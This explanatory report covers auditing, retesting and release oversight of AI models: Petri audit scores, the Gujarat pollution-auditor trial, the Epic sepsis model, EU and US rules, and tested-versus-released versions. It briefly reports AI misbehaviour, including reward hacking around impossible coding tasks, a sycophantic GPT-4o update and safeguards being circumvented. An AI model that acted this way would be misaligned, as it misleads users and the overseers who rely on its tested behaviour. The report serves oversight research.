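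Another weakness of automated audits is that the score can depend heavily on what the auditing model has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure reward hacking, meaning here that a model finds an unintended way around an impossible programming task. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on a 10-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier tests. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper behind those tests produced most of that increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor real software to base its scenarios on cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

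If the medical company reported 1.7 and an outsider reported 6.1, these results suggest checking what each auditing model had read before suspecting the company of hiding something.

### Who pays the auditor

None of these experiments gave an auditor a reason to please the client. The strongest evidence on the effect of such an incentive comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in 473 plants, run with the regulator.

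About half the plants chose and paid their own auditor, as before. For the others, the trial changed several things together:

- It assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

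Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, but a simple calculation suggests that they help each other. Suppose an auditor gains g by being lenient, has a probability p of being caught and loses L if that happens. Honesty pays when

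p × L > g

Suppose an auditor keeps a client worth $10,000 by being lenient, and back-checks catch one false report in ten. The auditor's loss from being caught would then have to exceed $100,000 to deter false reports. These figures are invented, but they suggest that back-checks alone would need severe penalties behind them. Back-checks raise the chance of catching a false report. Random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from leniency, because the client can no longer reward it with more work.

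Brundage and colleagues want AI companies and auditors to explore payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The Gujarat trial supports trying such measures, but nobody has run a comparable trial in AI, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The trial also doesn't show that AI auditors are as lenient as the factory auditors were.

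The most important difference is that chimney emissions have a legal limit. A reading is either above or below it, so a false report of compliance has a clear meaning. There is no comparable limit on how often a medical model may mistake angina for a pulled muscle. A lenient auditor could choose easy questions or describe a bad result gently without falsifying anything, and a back-check that repeated its tests would find every figure correct. A non-inferiority margin set before testing would partly make up for the lack of a legal limit, provided that the auditor or someone else outside the company had agreed to it.

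Truthful reports led to cleaner air, presumably because the regulator could act against polluting plants. A truthful report that a medical model got worse may change nothing if the company can ignore it. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. There may be too few for frontier models, though many more groups could test an 8-billion-parameter medical model.

Back-checks might work better for AI than for factories. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a second team can ask it the same questions under nearly the same conditions. For a small model, the computing would also cost little.

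### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A developer can report its results honestly and still be wrong about how a model will perform elsewhere. The standard example is several years old and involves a much simpler kind of model. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, offered a program that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported that the program had an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the program scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

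Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18 percent of stays and missed two-thirds of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 840 of the roughly 6,900 stays with alerts, or one in eight, involved sepsis.

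At least two things other than exaggeration by Epic could explain the gap. One is that Epic had developed the program on records from other health systems, whose patients and working habits may have differed from Michigan's. Epic made an argument of this kind when it objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the program before using it.

Another is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A program trained on billing records may partly learn to predict what doctors are about to do. It would then look accurate by Epic's definition and much less accurate by Michigan's, even for the same patients.

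The remaining explanation is bias, which could mean selective reporting or a choice of test that favoured the product without anyone intending to mislead.

Separating these explanations takes more than one outside score. In an invented example, a program scores 0.80 on the developer's records with the developer's definition, 0.74 on the new hospital's records with the same definition, and 0.63 on the new hospital's records with the hospital's definition. The new population would account for 0.06 of the gap and the new definition for 0.11, though the split could change if the tester switched the definition first. To look for bias, an outsider would rerun the developer's original test on the original records. If that gave 0.70 instead of 0.80, neither patients nor definitions could explain the difference. Wong and colleagues compared their result with Epic's published range and did not have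 all these scores, so their study is much stronger evidence that the gap exists than of what caused it.

Later events are consistent with the innocent explanations but don't rule out the other. In 2022, STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic had revised the program, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the program on their own data first. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original program did no better than chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, by which time a warning is of little use.

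Tests of language models can have the same problems. The medical company's staff wrote their 500 emergency cases in clear English, while a hospital's patients may be frightened, vague or writing in Spanish. The company counts a reply as cautious if it mentions urgent care anywhere, but the hospital might count it only if that advice comes first. Definitions are likely to differ even more for a behaviour such as sycophancy than for sepsis, because sepsis has a diagnosis, even if it can be disputed, while sycophancy is often measured only by a judge's opinion.

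The hospital's tester could run both models on the company's cases and on cases from the hospital's own patients, then score every reply by both rules. With 500 cases in each set, there would be 2,000 replies to score.

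## Rules on retesting, and whether the tested version is the released one

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the hospital runs its own cases on the cautious medical model, scores the replies and approves it. Two months later, the company trains the model on some new complaints, decides the change is too small to test again, and installs the new version. Or suppose the hospital was given a checkpoint from a week before training ended. In both cases the hospital's evaluation was sound, but its patients are using a model it never tested.

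### The one-third rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and its testing, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is roughly one that can do many kinds of task and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

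A common approximation for training is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the medical company's reference model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The company fine-tunes the model with one pass through 60,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 60 million tokens. This takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, 0.0004 percent of the original computation. To become a provider, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, about 83,000 times as many as it used.

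If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission's guidelines set the line at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. The medical company would still be more than 11,000 times below it. For models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the line is instead a third of 10²⁵. A modifier who crosses that line takes on heavier duties, including model evaluations and incident reports. Other modifiers who become providers only have to document what they changed.

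The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the developer counts as part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. The developer still has to keep its documents up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. But the one-third rule doesn't set a point at which the developer's updates need a fresh evaluation.

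The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### Why computation is a poor guide to behaviour

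With a threshold based on computation, a company can calculate the amount before training starts, and two companies will usually get the same answer. A threshold based on changed behaviour would require testing a model to find out whether it needs testing. The Commission also had the narrower purpose of deciding who should carry a provider's duties. It treats the one-third figure as an indication that a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and accepts that few modifications currently reach it.

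The amount of computation used to modify a model would be a poor trigger for retesting. In the matched comparison by Thede and colleagues, preference optimisation did less damage than instruction fine-tuning but probably used more computation, because each of its examples contains two answers instead of one. Merging and quantisation need little or no training, and changing a model's standing instructions needs none. Yet 8-bit quantisation brought back some of the refusals that Perplexity had trained out of R1 1776.

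An alternative that takes less work is to run a fixed set of questions after every change, however small, and repeat the full tests if more scores change than chance would explain. If rerunning the old model changes 1 percent of scores and the update changes 6 percent, the company has good reason to look further. This method can miss changes that the fixed questions don't cover, so it should supplement regular full tests.

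### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), includes the duty to use outside evaluators in Appendix 3.5.

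Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, says these evaluators' access should include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The Code allows two exceptions. One applies if a company makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but finds none. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

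The other exception matters more for modified models. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, the company has to show this, partly through comparable benchmark scores. Under the Code, it also matters whether the company knows of any difference between the models, such as a new capability or a weaker safeguard, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

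This sensibly avoids repeating months of work for a small update, but it works only if the company has looked for differences. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic also had good scores.

Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. Suppose a developer allows a 2-point fall in the share of dangerous requests its model refuses, and each of five updates lowers that share by 1 point. Every update passes if the developer compares it with the one before, but the fifth leaves the share 5 points lower than in the model outsiders tested. The Code requires the reference model to be one already shown to comply, which should prevent this if companies keep comparing their updates with that model.

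The European Commission's AI Office is still working out who should do these evaluations and how. It has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and is using its *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

### Minor updates in developers' own policies

Large developers also have safety policies that specify when a model needs a new assessment for catastrophic risks. The table compares three dated versions. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the others may have changed too. "Effective compute" means training computation adjusted for improvements in method.

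| Policy | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning (as an aim) |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
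| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, or an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |

The time limits in the first two are useful because they catch small changes that add up. OpenAI's exemption for incremental updates is harder to apply, since someone has to measure capability to learn that it rose unexpectedly. Most of these triggers concern gains in ability, so a model that became more willing to deceive users but no more capable after a short round of training could avoid retesting under all three until the next time limit.

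The policies leave developers similar freedom over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the twelve policies they scored. They also found revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. They note that when a company publishes no change log, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a weakened commitment.

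California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues write that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer whose framework exempts minor updates from retesting would probably not violate it by leaving one untested.

### Approving a change plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical devices that use AI differently. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

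For the medical company, such a plan might allow retraining every three months on new cases of chest pain. The company could release a new version under the plan only if that version recommended urgent care in at least 90 percent of 500 new emergency cases and no more than 10 percent of 500 minor ones, and stayed within 1 point of the authorised version on drug doses. The company and the regulator would have agreed on these targets before anyone saw a result.

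The approach suits a device with one job better than a general-purpose model. A program that reads X-rays can fail in relatively few ways, while a language model can get worse at Spanish after training on text about chest pain. A plan for a language model would therefore need to cover abilities that the change isn't meant to affect, and the tests would still miss some of them. Even so, a developer could adopt the idea without a regulator by publishing its plan and having an outside auditor check each update against it.

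### What audit laws ask an auditor to examine

Recent American audit rules and proposals differ in what the auditor has to examine.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues report that developers must also hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with that section of the law. The audit checks the company's conduct, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that released ten small updates without testing any of them, if its framework allowed that.

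The 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits. Legislators amended both bills, so developers should check the latest text and status before relying on either.

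On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, which no law enforces. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Measure | What the outsider examines | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers |
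| California SB 813 (2025 text) | A model or application, for certification | No, but certification would have brought legal protection |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nothing new; it set rules for auditors | Enrolment only |
| White House accord | A company's internal controls | No |

An audit of controls could still help with modified models. The auditor could ask who decides that an update is minor, pick ten of those decisions at random, and check what testing followed each. This would cost much less than testing ten models, and it could reveal that a company calls nearly every update minor.

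### Should outsiders have to approve a release?

None of the measures in the table requires a developer to get outside approval before release. Sexton, an adviser at the think tank Third Way, argues for such a requirement in *Check Before Launch* (2026). He points out that the United States already reviews medicines and nuclear technology before people use them, and that a developer can abandon voluntary review at any time. He also thinks the lack of a regular process has led to arbitrary decisions. In June 2026, the government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

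Sexton concedes that frontier models come out every few months, while an agency such as the FDA can take years to decide, and that a government with power over releases could use it against companies it dislikes. Private reviewers might be quicker and less political, but they could end up approving models without real scrutiny if the developers pay them. The federal centre that now runs voluntary tests of models has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million.

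The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would use licensed private reviewers. A reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

The case for compulsory review seems strongest when a developer can't reverse the release, as with downloadable weights like those of gpt-oss. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often restore the previous version within a day, so a mistake usually does less harm. But some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are quick enough to matter even then.

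Updates make the policy harder to design. If each review took six weeks, a developer that made five major updates a year would have a model under review for up to 30 weeks of the year. Sexton would cover frontier models, defined by training volume and capability, which leaves open how much an approved model can change before it needs another review. A review law would also need to let developers return to an approved version immediately. Otherwise, a faulty update could stay in use while the developer waited for permission to restore the older model.

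### When the tested version is not the released one

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous replies and choose the better one. The model in second place was an experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different and came about 32nd when LMArena ranked it. Meta's announcement had labelled the variant as experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

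The leaderboard result was probably accurate for the model that people voted on, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about the downloadable version, a different model with nearly the same name. Anyone who chose the downloadable version because of the ranking got a model that users liked much less.

Safety tests can also be run on a different version from the one released, for a more innocent reason. Thorough testing takes weeks, so it often has to start before training ends. OpenAI said in its December 2024 report on the reasoning model o1 that outside testers, and its own staff testing for catastrophic risks, had used a "near-final checkpoint". Later training improved how the model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied, and it ran other safety tests on the release version.

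That judgement may well have been right, since the later changes were small. But training that affects format can also affect safety scores, as happened with the models that learned to answer dangerous questions with a single letter. A reader can't tell from the word "near-final" whether the remaining training mattered.

Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations of frontier models have used checkpoints that testers reached over a network connection. Some of these deliberately differed from the public product, for example because the developer had removed safeguards. Testers can't use such versions to measure how often the public product refuses, so a report should state which version produced each result.

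### Hashes, a list of changes and a short retest

The first remedy is to record exactly what the testers used. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The medical company could give the hospital the hash of the tested weights and publish the hash of the released ones. If the two match, the weights are the same. The company should also record the standing instructions, sampling settings and serving software, because R1 1776 had a serious fault in its serving system even though its weights were sound.

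Hashes are easiest to check for downloadable models. When a model runs on a company's own servers, users can't see the weights, so they have to trust the company or an auditor who can inspect the servers. A different hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, because the hash can change after a month of further training or after saving identical weights in another file format.

The company therefore needs to list the changes it made after the test, such as "two more days of preference optimisation on 3,000 pairs", "quantised from 16 bits to 8" and "new instruction to keep replies under 200 words". The hospital could tell from this list that it should recheck long explanations and drug doses, but it could not tell that from the phrase "minor improvements".

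Finally, someone, preferably the people who tested the earlier version, should run a short test of the final one. This test can be small if late changes affect few answers. For example, if exactly one of the two versions is right on only 3 percent of items, about 460 items are enough to test for a loss of accuracy with a 2-point margin, assuming there was no real loss.

Rare faults need a different calculation. If a fault appears in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent prompts will reveal it at least once is

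1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 percent of replies, testing 300 prompts gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The hospital could use 300 new emergency cases and read every reply that doesn't recommend urgent care. This short retest would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one reply in 10,000, so it can't replace the longer evaluation.

The retest also has to finish while the company can still postpone the release. Acting on a bad result is harder once the company has announced a release date, so it would do better to schedule the test before announcing the date.
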